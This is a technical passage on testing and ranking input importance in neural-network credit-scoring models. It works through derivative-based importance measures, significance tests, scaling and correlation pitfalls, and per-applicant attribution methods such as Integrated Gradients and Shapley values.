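Counts and category codes take only separate values, with gaps between them. If half the borrowers have a one-month delay and half have a two-month delay, the earlier curve that climbs steeply between those values has a mean squared slope of 0.018 but a variance of 0.97. Because a tiny mean squared slope doesn't rule out a large variance for such inputs, an analyst should use the one-step differences or compute V_j directly.

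Long tails cause a different problem by making the constant C large. Roustant and colleagues show that C is never smaller than the variance of the input. In the Give Me Some Credit data, the top 1% of utilisation values average 574, which alone puts the variance above 3,000. Even a root mean square slope of 0.01 would therefore allow utilisation to add 0.3 to the variance of the log-odds. Heredia (2026) notes in *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* that some heavy-tailed distributions have no finite constant.

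One remedy is to weight the squared slopes before averaging them. For an input spread evenly between 0 and 1, the weight x(1 − x)/2 gives a bound that is exact for straight lines, where the ordinary bound is 22% too high. Heredia derives weighted inequalities for several inputs at once, including heavy-tailed and dependent inputs. These inequalities gave more accurate estimates than the classical one on a model of river flooding with dependent inputs.

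### A simulation in which the rankings disagree

Horel and Giesecke's simulation, which the fitted slopes matched so well, also contains a clear reversal. Its formula was

Y = 8 + X1² + X2 X3 + cos X4 + exp(X5 X6) + 0.1 X7 + noise

with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and an eighth, X8, that has no effect. Besides the mean squared slopes, they computed leave-one-out losses, retraining the network without each input in turn. The table sets their results beside the exact values.

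| Input | Mean squared slope, network | Exact | Leave-one-out loss, network | Exact V_j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1.31 | 1.333 | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| X2 and X3, each | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.111 |
| X4 | 0.267 | 0.273 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| X5 and X6, each | 0.48 | 0.487 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| X7 | 0.0101 | 0.0100 | 0.0035 | 0.0033 |
| X8 | 0.000004 | 0 | 0.000003 | 0 |

X1 has by far the largest mean squared slope, but it ranks fifth by leave-one-out loss, behind X5, X6, X2 and X3. The other inputs are in the same order by both measures.

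Both figures for X1 follow from the averages of X1² and X1⁴ between −1 and 1, which are 1/3 and 1/5. The slope of X1² is 2X1, so the mean squared slope is 4 × 1/3 = 4/3. The variance of X1² is the average of X1⁴ minus the square of the average of X1², or 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 (about 0.089).

For X2, the slope is X3, so the mean squared slope is 1/3. With X3 fixed, the term is linear in X2 and has variance X3²/3, which averages to 1/9, or 0.111, over X3.

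The reversal occurs because X1's term is a square. As X1 goes from −1 to 1, the term falls from 1 to 0 and rises back to 1, so much of the movement cancels out, while a straight line like X2's keeps moving in one direction. The variance is a third of the mean squared slope for the line, but only a fifteenth for the square. X1 has four times the mean squared slope of X2 but only a fifth as much variance per unit of squared slope, so its variance is 80% of X2's.

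Horel and Giesecke say that leave-one-out loss understates the influence of X1, but it would be equally fair to say that the slopes exaggerate it. The slopes would be the better guide if a borrower could change X1 slightly, while leave-one-out loss would be more useful to a lender deciding which data to stop buying. The two measures can disagree without violating the Poincaré bound, which is 0.41 × 1.33, or about 0.54, six times the actual variance.

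X7 shows why significance needs to be tested separately from importance. The total variance of the formula without noise is 0.356, and the bound limits X7's share to 1.2%, so an analyst using a 5% cut-off could ignore it. But X7 has a real effect, unlike X8. A trained network gives both inputs slopes that aren't exactly zero, and the two inputs would be harder to tell apart with less data or more noise.

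### Horel and Giesecke's significance test

The test assumes that the outcome is an unknown function of the inputs plus noise, Y = f_0(X) + ε. It has four steps.

1. The null hypothesis is that the true function has no slope in x_j anywhere, so that λ_j = E[(∂f_0/∂x_j)²] = 0. If f_0 is linear, this just means that the weight on x_j is zero, which is the hypothesis of the ordinary t-test.
2. The statistic is the mean squared slope of the fitted network over the data, without the square root or the rescaling to 100.
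3. The analyst works out how large this statistic would typically be if the null hypothesis were true.
4. If the actual statistic is above the 95th percentile of that distribution, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

The mathematical difficulty is in step 3. Horel and Giesecke let the number of hidden units grow with the number of observations n, and study the error of the fitted network, f_n − f_0. With d inputs, they multiply this error by

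r_n = (n / log n)^((d + 1)/(4d + 2))

As n grows, the rescaled error behaves like a random function, h*. To define h*, imagine giving every admissible function a random height, with all the heights jointly normal and similar functions getting similar heights. The function with the greatest height is h*. If the null hypothesis is true, f_0 has no slope in x_j, so any slope in the network is error, and

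r_n² × (mean squared slope of f_n) → E[(∂h*/∂x_j)²]

Under further conditions, they can write this limit in terms of weighted sums of squared standard normal variables. They call it a mixture of chi-square distributions.

With 23 inputs, as in the Taiwan data, r_n² grows roughly with the square root of n, so quadrupling the data only about halves the mean squared slope that an irrelevant input gets by chance. In a linear regression, quadrupling the data would cut the squared weight of such an input to about a quarter.

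Horel and Giesecke compute the limit in two ways. The series method writes h* as a sum of sine and cosine waves, keeps only the first few frequencies and draws 10,000 random samples from the result. It requires a constant B that limits how large and how rough the true function can be. B is unknown, so they add several inputs of pure noise, refit the network and choose B to match the largest slope statistic among those inputs.

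The discretisation method replaces the space of all admissible functions with 500 networks that have random weights. The analyst draws a random height for each network, picks the network with the greatest height and records its mean squared slope for x_j. Repeating this 10,000 times gives the distribution. To save computation, Horel and Giesecke draw the heights independently, although similar networks should have similar heights.

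They then ran the tests on 250 datasets generated from the formula above. The table shows how often each test gave a significant result for an input at the 5% level.

| Input | Series method | Discretisation method | t-test in a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 to X6 | 100% | 100% | 5% to 10% |
| X7 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| X8 (no effect) | 35% | 0% | 4% |

The linear model detects only the linear term, which is a good argument for testing with a network. But with the series method, an irrelevant input tests as significant seven times as often as it should. Horel and Giesecke suggest that the limiting distribution may underestimate how much the statistic varies in finite samples.

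They describe the discretisation method as having perfect power and size. But a correct test at the 5% level should find X8 significant in about 12 of the 250 datasets, and this one never did, so its threshold is too high. It still found all the real effects because the signals were so strong. The mean squared slope of X7, the weakest real input, is 2,400 times that of X8, and any threshold between the two would have given a perfect score. In a second run, with correlations of 0.1 to 0.5 between some of the inputs, the method found X8 significant in 0.4% of datasets and again found all the real effects. Noisier outcomes would make a harder test, because the threshold, as they describe it, depends on the inputs, the sample size and how the random networks are drawn, but not on the noise in the outcome, and default data are very noisy.

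### From house prices to default data

Horel and Giesecke applied the discretisation method to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, between 1970 and 2017. The network predicted the logarithm of the price from 68 inputs, all scaled to the same variance. The last sale price had the largest statistic, at 1.64, followed by land area at 1.62 and the month of sale at 1.34. Floor area came tenth, at 0.057.

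Only four of the 68 inputs were insignificant, and all four measured changes in median prices. The test therefore ruled out few inputs, as often happens with large datasets, where a test can detect even very weak effects. The size of the test statistic was more informative than whether an input was significant.

The theory rests on three assumptions that most default models break:

- The network has one hidden layer with S-shaped activations. Known limits on the complexity of deeper networks don't satisfy a condition that the proof needs.
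- Training minimises squared error, and the noise has the same variance for everybody. Scoring models usually maximise the likelihood of the observed defaults. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.01 for a borrower with a 1% probability of default and 0.25 for one at 50%.
- The inputs are continuous, and every combination of values within their ranges is possible.

The third assumption excludes the repayment codes in the Taiwan data and the late-payment counts in Give Me Some Credit, which are the top-ranked inputs in Chen and Ye's models. It also excludes the month of sale in the house-price data, which takes only twelve values. The 2018 Taiwan network has the right architecture, with one layer of tanh units, but it predicts a yes-or-no outcome from coded inputs. A lender who applied the test to it would have no guarantee that the false-positive rate matched the nominal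 5% level.

### Tests that retrain the network

Mandel and Barnett (2023), in *Permutation-based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks*, avoid the limiting distribution by creating data in which the null hypothesis is true. They train a network on the real data and compute the mean squared slope for x_j. They then shuffle the values of x_j, train a new network and compute the statistic again. After 500 rounds, the p-value is the share of shuffled datasets in which the statistic is larger than in the real data. Permutation importance also involves shuffling, but it keeps the original model.

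Mandel and Barnett point out that the test works for any network with computable slopes, including a neural additive model. In simulations with 500 observations and independent inputs, the test gave false positives in 2.4% to 5.6% of cases for networks with one or two hidden layers. When the outcome depended on products of inputs with sharp kinks, the test found real effects much more often than tests based on a linear or smooth additive model.

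They also tried it on a binary outcome, whether a person has Parkinson's disease, using summary measures of five genes from 2,890 people. It identified the same two genes as the linear and additive models, with p-values of <0.001 and 0.010. This is reassuring about binary outcomes, but there is no sign that the network found anything the simpler models missed.

One drawback is the amount of computation, since testing all 23 inputs in the Taiwan data with 500 rounds each would mean training 11,500 networks. Another is that shuffling an input also destroys its relationship with the other inputs. When Mandel and Barnett gave the inputs an average correlation of 0.13, the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 9%, and at 0.60 it reached 32%. Taiwan's monthly bills and repayment statuses are closely related, so the test would risk false positives there.

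A companion test checks whether an effect is linear by looking for a pattern in how the slopes deviate from their mean. It wrongly flagged 5% of linear effects as curved and detected 86% to 100% of the curved ones. The test gives a p-value for linearity, which an analyst would otherwise judge by eye from the spread of the slopes.

### Bayesian tests and recent work

*Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of fixed values. Each draw of the weights gives a different slope for the same applicant, so each applicant has a distribution of slopes. The evidence for a zero slope is 1 minus the total probability of the slopes that are more plausible than zero. This evidence is 1 when zero is at the peak of the distribution and close to 0 when zero is far out in the tail.

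The test gives a result for each applicant. In the 2020 formula, the slope for X4 is −sin X4, and the evidence for a zero slope is indeed close to 1 for cases where X4 is near zero. An input can therefore be significant for the whole portfolio but not for an applicant on a flat part of the curve. To judge an input overall, Liu and colleagues take the median of the evidence across cases.

The 2020 simulation was repeated with noise a hundred times larger. The slope-based evidence for no effect was 0.637 for X8, 0.278 for X7 and at most 0.029 for the others. X8 stands out, but X7 is much less clear than in the original experiment, and there is no natural cut-off like 5%. The bootstrap also correctly identified X8 as having no effect, with a p-value of 0.383, compared with 0.027 or less for every other input.

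The Bayesian test did better than the bootstrap on larger problems. With 100 inputs, half of them irrelevant, and 10,000 observations, it classified every input correctly, while only about 55% of the inputs the bootstrap flagged as significant had any effect. With 1,000 observations, about 18% of the inputs flagged by the slope-based version of the Bayesian test were irrelevant, and it missed 16% of the relevant ones. Many lenders have more than 1,000 applicants, but far fewer defaults than applicants.

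Two papers from 2026 return to classical p-values for deep networks. *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses a model that first combines the inputs into a few weighted sums. It then tests whether an input's weights in these sums are all zero, using a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per sum. An input whose weights are all zero has a slope of zero everywhere, so the null hypothesis is the same as Horel and Giesecke's, but the limiting distribution is available in any statistics package.

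*Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* (2026) is closer to credit scoring because it deals with deep ReLU networks and yes-or-no outcomes. Many tests of this kind compare the loss with and without an input, which normally means training a second network. Lazy training reduces the computation by treating the network as linear in small changes to its weights, so an analyst can approximate the second network from the first. A test based on losses doesn't need slopes, so it can handle late-payment counts and category codes without special difficulty.

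## How units, thresholds, rare groups and correlated inputs distort the ranking

A significance test can show that an input has some effect, but the ranking can still change with the unit of income or the random numbers used in training. Credit data contain sharp thresholds, amounts with huge outliers, small groups of very late payers and inputs that nearly duplicate one another. Each of these can change an input's rank while the model's predictions stay almost the same.

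### Units and heavy tails

Because slopes depend on an input's unit, changing the unit can reorder the ranking. Suppose each additional dollar of income lowers the log-odds of default by 0.00002 and each late payment raises them by 0.6. Income gets 0.003% of the sensitivity importance if the model measures it in dollars, 3.2% if in thousands of dollars, and 77% if in hundreds of thousands. A ranking with every currency amount at the bottom and every ratio at the top is a typical sign of this problem.

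Pizarroso and colleagues advise analysts to put the inputs on a common scale first. The usual way is to standardise them by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a slope gives the change in output per standard deviation of the input. Akazan and Mbingui also allow scaling by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the values. For bell-shaped inputs the choice does not affect the ranking, because the interquartile range is always about 1.35 standard deviations.

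For heavy-tailed inputs, the choice can determine the ranking. The table compares two inputs from the Taiwan data, using the distributions Lin and Wang report. It assumes that the output changes at the same rate per New Taiwan dollar of either input.

| Scaling unit | August payment | Credit limit | Importance of payment relative to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 23,041 | 129,748 | 0.18 |
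| Interquartile range | 4,167 | 190,000 | 0.02 |
| Full range | 1,684,259 | 990,000 | 1.70 |

The payment's relative importance varies almost 80-fold, and with the full range as the unit it overtakes the credit limit.

Three-quarters of card holders paid 5,000 or less in August, but the largest payment was 1,684,259. After standardising, a payment of zero becomes −0.26, 5,000 becomes −0.04 and the largest payment becomes 73. Suppose the log-odds fall by 0.5 between payments of zero and 5,000, then stay level. The root mean square slope is about 2.0. An evenly spread input that lowers the log-odds by 0.5 over its whole range has a standardised slope of only 0.14, so the payment gets 14 times the importance for the same total effect. The opposite error can occur when a network fails to learn such an abrupt fall, as probably happened with utilisation in Give Me Some Credit, and the input gets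 almost no importance.

Taking logarithms shortens the tail. On the scale ln(1 + x), payments of 0, 833, 5,000 and 1,684,259 become 0, 6.7, 8.5 and 14.3. But payments between 0 and 833 then take up nearly half the scale, although only a quarter of card holders fall in that range. Capping the largest payments keeps the ordinary ones on their original scale and is easier to explain. Whatever the analyst chooses, it makes sense to publish the scaling with the ranking and to check whether a different scaling changes the order.

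### The Polish bankruptcy data

In Chen and Ye's bankruptcy example, one badly spread input caused second derivatives to miss an interaction between two financial ratios. The data link Polish companies' ratios to their status five years later. Chen and Ye started with 64 ratios, removed highly correlated ones until 34 were left, and replaced 5,835 missing values with the average for the ratio. Logistic regression then reached an AUC of 67.7%, the NAM 88.5% and the fully connected network 90.8%. The difference between the last two suggested an interaction that the NAM couldn't represent.

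The ratio of operating profit to financial expenses interacts with the ratio of operating expenses to total liabilities. The second derivatives didn't reveal this because the effect of the expenses ratio reverses only in the top tenth of profit ratios. Those range from somewhere above 10 to about two million, so the change per unit is tiny. Standardising wouldn't have helped, because the largest value alone puts the standard deviation above 24,000. Profit ratios of 0 and 10 would be 0.0004 standard deviations apart.

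Refitting revealed the interaction because it measures lost accuracy, which doesn't depend on the distance between values. Keeping the profit and expense ratios apart lowered AUC by 3.2 points, while separating either of them from the third curved input, the logarithm of total assets, lowered it by at most half a point.

Chen and Ye also split the companies into ten groups of about 700 by each of the two ratios and plotted the bankruptcy rate for each combination of groups. This plot also showed the unusual pattern, since equal-sized groups don't depend on how far apart the values are. But the average combination has fewer than three bankruptcies, so the plot is weak evidence by itself.

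Some of the pattern in the top tenth of profit ratios could also come from how missing values were filled in. The largest value alone adds 290 to the average, so a company whose missing ratio was replaced with that average may have landed in the top tenth.

### Thresholds and whole numbers

Default risk often jumps at a threshold, such as a two-month delay. Suppose an input is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and its curve is level except for a ramp of width w, where it climbs by h. The slope is h/w on the ramp, where a share w of applicants are, and 0 elsewhere. So

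root mean square slope = √[ w × (h/w)² ] = h/√w

The table gives the exact values for a ramp in the middle of the range.

| Width of ramp | Total rise | Root mean square slope | Mean absolute slope | Maximum slope | Variance of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | h | 2h | h | 4h | 0.208h² |
| 0.01 | h | 10h | h | 100h | 0.248h² |

Narrowing the ramp's width from 0.25 to 0.01 makes its importance five times as large, although an applicant who crosses it still gains only h. If the model's only other input has a linear effect that rises by h, the same narrowing increases the ramp's share of the total importance from 67% to 91%.

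The variance rises by only 19%, and the mean absolute slope doesn't change. When a curve never falls and the input is evenly spread, the mean absolute slope is the total rise. So when the root mean square slope is far above the mean absolute slope, the curve's height or variance is a better guide to how much the input matters.

When a ramp is very narrow, the estimate also depends heavily on how many applicants happen to fall on it. With a width of 0.001 and 1,000 applicants, there is a 37% chance that nobody is on the ramp, and the input then gets zero importance. If one applicant is on the ramp, the root mean square slope is 32h.

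With counts, the whole steep part can lie between two whole numbers, where no applicant can be. Consider three curves for the number of late payments m:

f(m) = hm

f(m) = h × [m − sin(2πm)/(2π)]

f(m) = h × [m + sin(2πm)/(2π)]

The three curves agree at every whole number, so they give every borrower the same score and repayment data cannot distinguish between them. But their slopes at whole numbers are h, 0 and 2h. The one-step difference is h for all three.

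Rare values cause a similar problem. For August, Lin and Wang's tables list 15,730 Taiwanese card holders with revolving credit (code 0), 3,927 who were two months late (code 2) and only 28 who were one month late (code 1). For September, 3,688 were one month late. The data therefore barely constrain where the August curve rises between codes 0 and 2. The slopes at those two codes account for much of the August input's importance, and they depend largely on how the network interpolates between them.

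### Rare groups and α-curves

Averaging over a portfolio can hide an input that strongly affects the scores of a few people. In September, 463 of the 30,000 card holders, or 1.5%, were at least three months late. Suppose input A has a slope of 3 for them and 0 for everyone else, while input B has a slope of 0.5 for everybody. The root mean square slope is 0.37 for A and 0.50 for B, so B ranks first, although the riskiest borrowers are six times as sensitive to A as to B.

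The α-curves in *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* replace the single average with a whole family:

M_α = [ (1/n) × Σ_i |∂f(x^i)/∂x_j|^α ]^(1/α)

M_α is the mean absolute slope at α = 1 and the root mean square slope at α = 2. As α grows, the steepest slopes count for more, and M_α approaches the maximum absolute slope. The researchers plot M_α for α from 1 to 16 and add the maximum at the end.

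| α | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 2.31 | 0.50 |
| Maximum | 3.00 | 0.50 |

An α-curve never falls. If it is level, as for B, the slope has the same size for everyone. If it starts near zero and then climbs, as for A, the input matters only in a small region. The researchers warn against dropping such an input without a closer look. They consider an input safe to drop only if even the maximum of its curve is low.

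A lender concerned about noisy data would look at low values of α, while one concerned about a single manipulated application would look at the maximum slope. If every applicant's input may be off by up to the same small amount, the mean absolute slope determines the largest possible sum of the output errors, and the root mean square slope determines the largest possible square root of their summed squares. If the whole error can instead fall on one applicant, the maximum slope determines the worst case.

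The researchers' main example shows that the high end of the curve can also mislead. They drew 50,000 cases with standard normal inputs and the output

Y = X1² + 2 X2 + 0.1 × ∛X3

At α = 2, X3 ranks far below X1 and X2, and measures based on Shapley values and on shuffling agree. Above α = 4, its curve rises sharply because the cube root is so steep near zero. The researchers conclude that changes in X3 near zero cause large changes in Y, but moving X3 from −0.001 to 0.001 changes Y by only 0.02. The whole cube-root term varies by only about 0.3 across the dataset, so the low rank was right. Even at α = 2, the measure is unreliable for this input, because the true mean squared slope is infinite and the estimate keeps growing with the sample size.

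A rising α-curve is therefore a reason to check how far the output moves across the steep region. The researchers acknowledge that it can't show whether the steepness comes from the input's own curve or from an interaction. Its upper end also depends on very few cases. In a network trained on 442 diabetes patients, blood pressure ranked fifth at low α and second at the maximum, where the score is the slope for a single patient.

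### Inputs that carry the same information

Suppose two inputs are near copies, such as the same debt reported by two credit bureaus. A model with slopes of 2 and 0 for them gives almost the same scores as one with slopes of 1 and 1, or 3 and −1, because a borrower's debt counts about twice in each case. Which model the lender gets depends largely on chance. The last column shows the share of total importance that an unrelated third input with a slope of 1 would get if it were added to the model.

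| Slopes for the two copies | Share of first copy | Share of second copy | Share of a third input, if included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| 1 and 1 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 3 and −1 | 75% | 25% | 20% |

With slopes of 3 and −1, the third input loses importance even though its own effect is the same, and more debt on the second report appears to lower the risk. An individual monotonicity constraint would rule out this model, but it couldn't be used to choose between the other two.

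Adding the two slopes before squaring them gives 2 in every row. This measures the response when both inputs rise together, as they are likely to do for borrowers. Bosschieter and colleagues found the same stability when measuring importance by the height of the curves. They made the outcome depend on only one input and varied that input's correlation with a second. The pair's combined importance stayed constant, although at perfect correlation each input got half of it.

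Real inputs are seldom perfect copies of each other, and with enough data a model can estimate their effects separately. If two standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.95 and true slopes of 1, a logistic regression on 30,000 borrowers with a default rate of 22% would estimate each slope with a standard error of roughly 0.04. With 2,000 borrowers and 100 defaults, the standard error would be about 0.33, and the two estimated shares could easily be 65% and 35%.

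### Concurvity

In additive models, the curves can duplicate one another even when the inputs don't. Statisticians call this concurvity, and *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) traces concern about it back to 1989. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of a constant c and curves g_j, not all zero, such that

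c + g_1(x_1) + ... + g_p(x_p) = 0

for every case in the data. Anyone can add a multiple of these curves to the model's shape functions without changing a single prediction in the dataset. The slopes, however, do change.

In one example, the inputs are X1 = Z and X2 = |Z|, where Z is standard normal, and the outcome equals X2. The two inputs have no correlation, so the usual check for correlated inputs does not flag them. Yet the curves a|X1| and (1 − a)X2 add up to the outcome for any a between 0 and 1. X1's share of the sensitivity importance is a, so it can be anything from 0% to 100%. The curves of an ordinary NAM trained on these data had a correlation of 0.92.

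Siems and colleagues reduce concurvity by adding a penalty to the training objective, equal to the average absolute correlation between pairs of fitted curves. In the example above, this reduced the correlation to −0.03 with little loss of accuracy. When they made X1 and X2 exact copies, the penalised NAM relied on one or the other, depending on its random starting weights. The penalty therefore makes the ranking easier to read, but the ranking still changes with retraining.

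The penalty seems less suitable when both inputs really matter. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and straight-line effects, those effects also have a correlation of 0.9, however steep the lines are. Training can then reduce the penalty only by bending one line or flattening it completely. This may well apply to the monthly repayment statuses in the Taiwan data.

Some curves can still be well determined when a model has concurvity. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compares four ways of fitting an additive model to the same data and finds that most of their curves agree closely, even though one method produces staircases and others smooth lines. The exceptions are the curves for the average numbers of rooms and bedrooms in houses, two inputs with a correlation above 0.8. The data determine the sum of these two curves well, but not each curve separately.

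### Combinations that no borrower has

Pizarroso and colleagues consider the sensitivity method's use of real data points an advantage. Methods that vary one input while fixing the others at chosen values can describe borrowers who don't exist. But partial derivatives have a milder form of the same problem when inputs are correlated. The derivative for the August bill measures how the prediction changes as that bill rises and the September bill stays the same, even though the September bill probably includes much of the same debt. Few card holders differ from one another in this way, so the training data contain little evidence about the slope in that direction.

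The problem becomes severe if the analyst weights all combinations of inputs equally, as Horel and Giesecke's method permits. The repayment codes that occur in the six months of Taiwan data allow about 1.46 million combinations, and 30,000 card holders can cover at most 2% of them. The uncovered combinations include being eight months late in September after having paid in full in August. An equally weighted average would therefore mostly describe how the network extrapolates.

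### Rankings from retrained models

Results on real data contradict Pizarroso and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their simulation, that accurate networks have the same derivatives however they are built. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, used derivatives to rank the inputs for individual decisions. On German Credit, a small public dataset of loan applicants, networks of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important inputs. A ranking averaged over all applicants should be steadier.

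They also prove that two models can make the same decision in every case but have arbitrarily different slopes away from the border between acceptance and refusal. This matters less to lenders who use the probability of default itself, because two models that give the same probabilities everywhere must have the same slopes.

A newer theorem applies to any importance measure. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that no ranking of interchangeable inputs can be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties all at once. If two inputs are interchangeable, training can produce one model that relies more on the first and an equally good model that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking without ties would have to reverse their order between the two models, which would make it unstable. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable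 only if it reports the two inputs as tied.

Their measurements on credit data use SHAP values from XGBoost models, so they are only indirect evidence about slopes. On German Credit, the order of two minor inputs, the applicant's job and whether they have a telephone, flipped in 40% of comparisons. There were only five models, so one or two of them gave a different order from the rest. On Lending Club data, the borrower's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but their order never flipped, because age was about three times as important. Correlation seems to upset a ranking only when the inputs are also about equally important.

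Importance rankings appear to be less stable for neural networks than for tree models. On a breast-cancer dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that 87% of pairs of inputs changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons between neural networks, against 37% for XGBoost. Most of this instability comes from the networks themselves, since repeating the SHAP calculation on a single network gave only 11%. Some also comes from changing the test data with each model, since XGBoost's figure fell to 23% when the researchers kept the test data fixed.

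*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports similar results. Two neural networks trained with different random seeds shared, on average, fewer than three of their top five inputs, while two tree ensembles shared more than four. Correlations between whole rankings can hide such differences because they depend mostly on the many inputs that barely matter. In Lin and Wang's 100 models of the Taiwan data, the rankings had an overall agreement of 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1, despite the large shifts in the middle of the rankings.

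The usual remedy is to train several models and average them. Averaging the models' outputs before computing slopes works better than averaging the importances afterwards. Suppose one network has slopes of 3 and −1 for two near copies, and another has −1 and 3. The averaged network has slopes of 1 and 1, so the excess cancels. Averaging the importances would give 2 and 2, which still overstates the pair's importance relative to the other inputs. The lender should also use the averaged network for scoring, because otherwise the ranking describes a model that nobody uses.

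Caraker and colleagues give a formula for the number of models needed:

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

A lender can rank two inputs by their average importance across several models. The number of models needed depends on the true difference in importance, Δ, and on how much that difference typically varies from one model to the next, σ. If Δ is half of σ, averaging 11 models puts the inputs in the wrong order about 5% of the time. If Δ is a tenth of σ, the lender needs 271 models for the same error rate. If the inputs are equally important, no number of models is enough.

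The researchers recommend averaging at least 25 models, but this isn't always enough. On the Taiwan data, the order of two monthly bills with a correlation of 0.95 still flipped in 16% of comparisons between averages of 25 models. For one pair of inputs in the breast-cancer data, the order flipped in 45% of comparisons between single models and 30% between averages of 25. The rate fell to zero for averages of 50, but the researchers had trained only 50 models, so there was no second average to compare. For inputs as similar as Taiwan's monthly bills, it would be more honest to report one importance for the whole group.

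## Explaining one applicant's score with gradients, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LIME

Analysts commonly use five methods to explain why one applicant got a particular score: the gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, baseline Shapley values and LIME. A portfolio ranking, however stable, doesn't explain individual scores. The five methods can give different results for the same applicant and model, mostly because they measure different things.

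### Five calculations for one applicant

Consider an additive model with

log-odds = −3 + min(x1, 2) + 0.5 x2

where x1 is the number of late payments and x2 is the number of recent applications for credit. The term min(x1, 2) is the smaller of x1 and 2, so late payments after the second add nothing. An applicant with four late payments and one recent application has log-odds of −0.5 and a probability of default of 37.8%. The baseline is a person with neither, who has log-odds of −3 and a probability of 4.7%.

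The gradient is the list of the applicant's sensitivities:

∂f(x)/∂x_j

The gradient here is (0, 0.5), because the curve for late payments is flat at four late payments. The local importance measure of Horel and colleagues, which squares these slopes, would give late payments 0 and credit applications 100.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the applicant's own value:

x_j × ∂f(x)/∂x_j

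This makes the result independent of units, because changing a unit scales the slope and the value in opposite directions. For this applicant the result is again (0, 0.5).

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced Integrated Gradients in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The analyst draws a straight line from the baseline x' to the applicant x, averages an input's slope along the line and multiplies by the distance that the input travels:

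IG_j = (x_j − x'_j) × ∫ ∂f(x' + t(x − x'))/∂x_j dt, with t running from 0 to 1

Late payments rise from 0 to 4 along the line from the baseline to the applicant. The slope of the log-odds with respect to late payments is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The attribution for credit applications is 0.5. The two attributions add up to 2.5, the difference between the applicant's log-odds and the baseline's.

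Software replaces the integral with an average over points on the line. *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending* (Modarres, Louie and colleagues, 2018) reports that 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5%, but 20 can be too few if there is a kink. In this example, 20 evenly spaced points give 1.8 for late payments if the software assigns a slope of 0 at the kink. The attributions then add up to 2.3 instead of 2.5, so checking the total reveals the error.

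Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. For the baseline version, the analyst starts with the baseline's values, switches the inputs one at a time to the applicant's values and records how much the output changes at each switch. An input's attribution is its average change over every possible order:

BS_j = Σ_S w(S) × [f(S and j switched) − f(S switched)]

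w(S) = |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!

Here S runs over all sets of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S and m is the number of inputs in the model. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed this version in *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019). In the example, switching late payments adds 2 and switching applications adds 0.5 in either order, so the attributions are (2, 0.5).

LIME fits its linear model to the network's outputs for artificial applicants z_k, with a larger weight π for those closer to the real one. It chooses the constant a and the slopes b_j that minimise

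Σ_k π(z_k) × [f(z_k) − a − Σ_j b_j z_kj]² + a penalty for using many inputs

LIME's explanation consists of the slopes b_j, which depend on the range of values it samples. If it samples late payments evenly between 2 and 6 and fits the slopes without a penalty, the slope for late payments is 0, the same as the gradient. If it samples evenly between 0 and 8, the slope is 0.16. Bücker and colleagues list as a drawback that LIME's contributions don't add up to the model's prediction.

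The table gives the other four explanations on both scales.

| Method | Late payments, log-odds | Applications, log-odds | Late payments, probability | Applications, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.118 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 0.5 | 0.243 | 0.087 |
| Baseline Shapley | 2 | 0.5 | 0.262 | 0.069 |

### Why the attributions agree in an additive model

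Integrated Gradients and baseline Shapley values agree on the log-odds scale because the model is additive. With log-odds b + f_1(x_1) + ... + f_m(x_m), the slope for x_j is f_j'(x_j), and Integrated Gradients becomes

IG_j = (x_j − x'_j) × ∫ f_j'(x'_j + t(x_j − x'_j)) dt = f_j(x_j) − f_j(x'_j)

since adding up a curve's slope between two points gives its change in height. For the Shapley value, switching x_j changes only the term f_j, so the recorded change is f_j(x_j) − f_j(x'_j) in every order, and so is the average.

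Because of this identity, a lender with a neural additive model can read either attribution off the plotted curves, without sampling or approximation. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) starts from the identity and extends it to models with interactions.

The gradient f_j'(x_j) is the slope of the curve at the applicant's value, which doesn't determine how much the curve changes between the baseline and that value. Gradient times input can therefore be too low or too high. It gives late payments 0 when they contribute 2. In the earlier model with the term 2u², where u is the share of the card limit in use, the slope is 2 for an applicant at half the limit. Gradient times input gives 1, but the term adds only 0.5 relative to an unused card.

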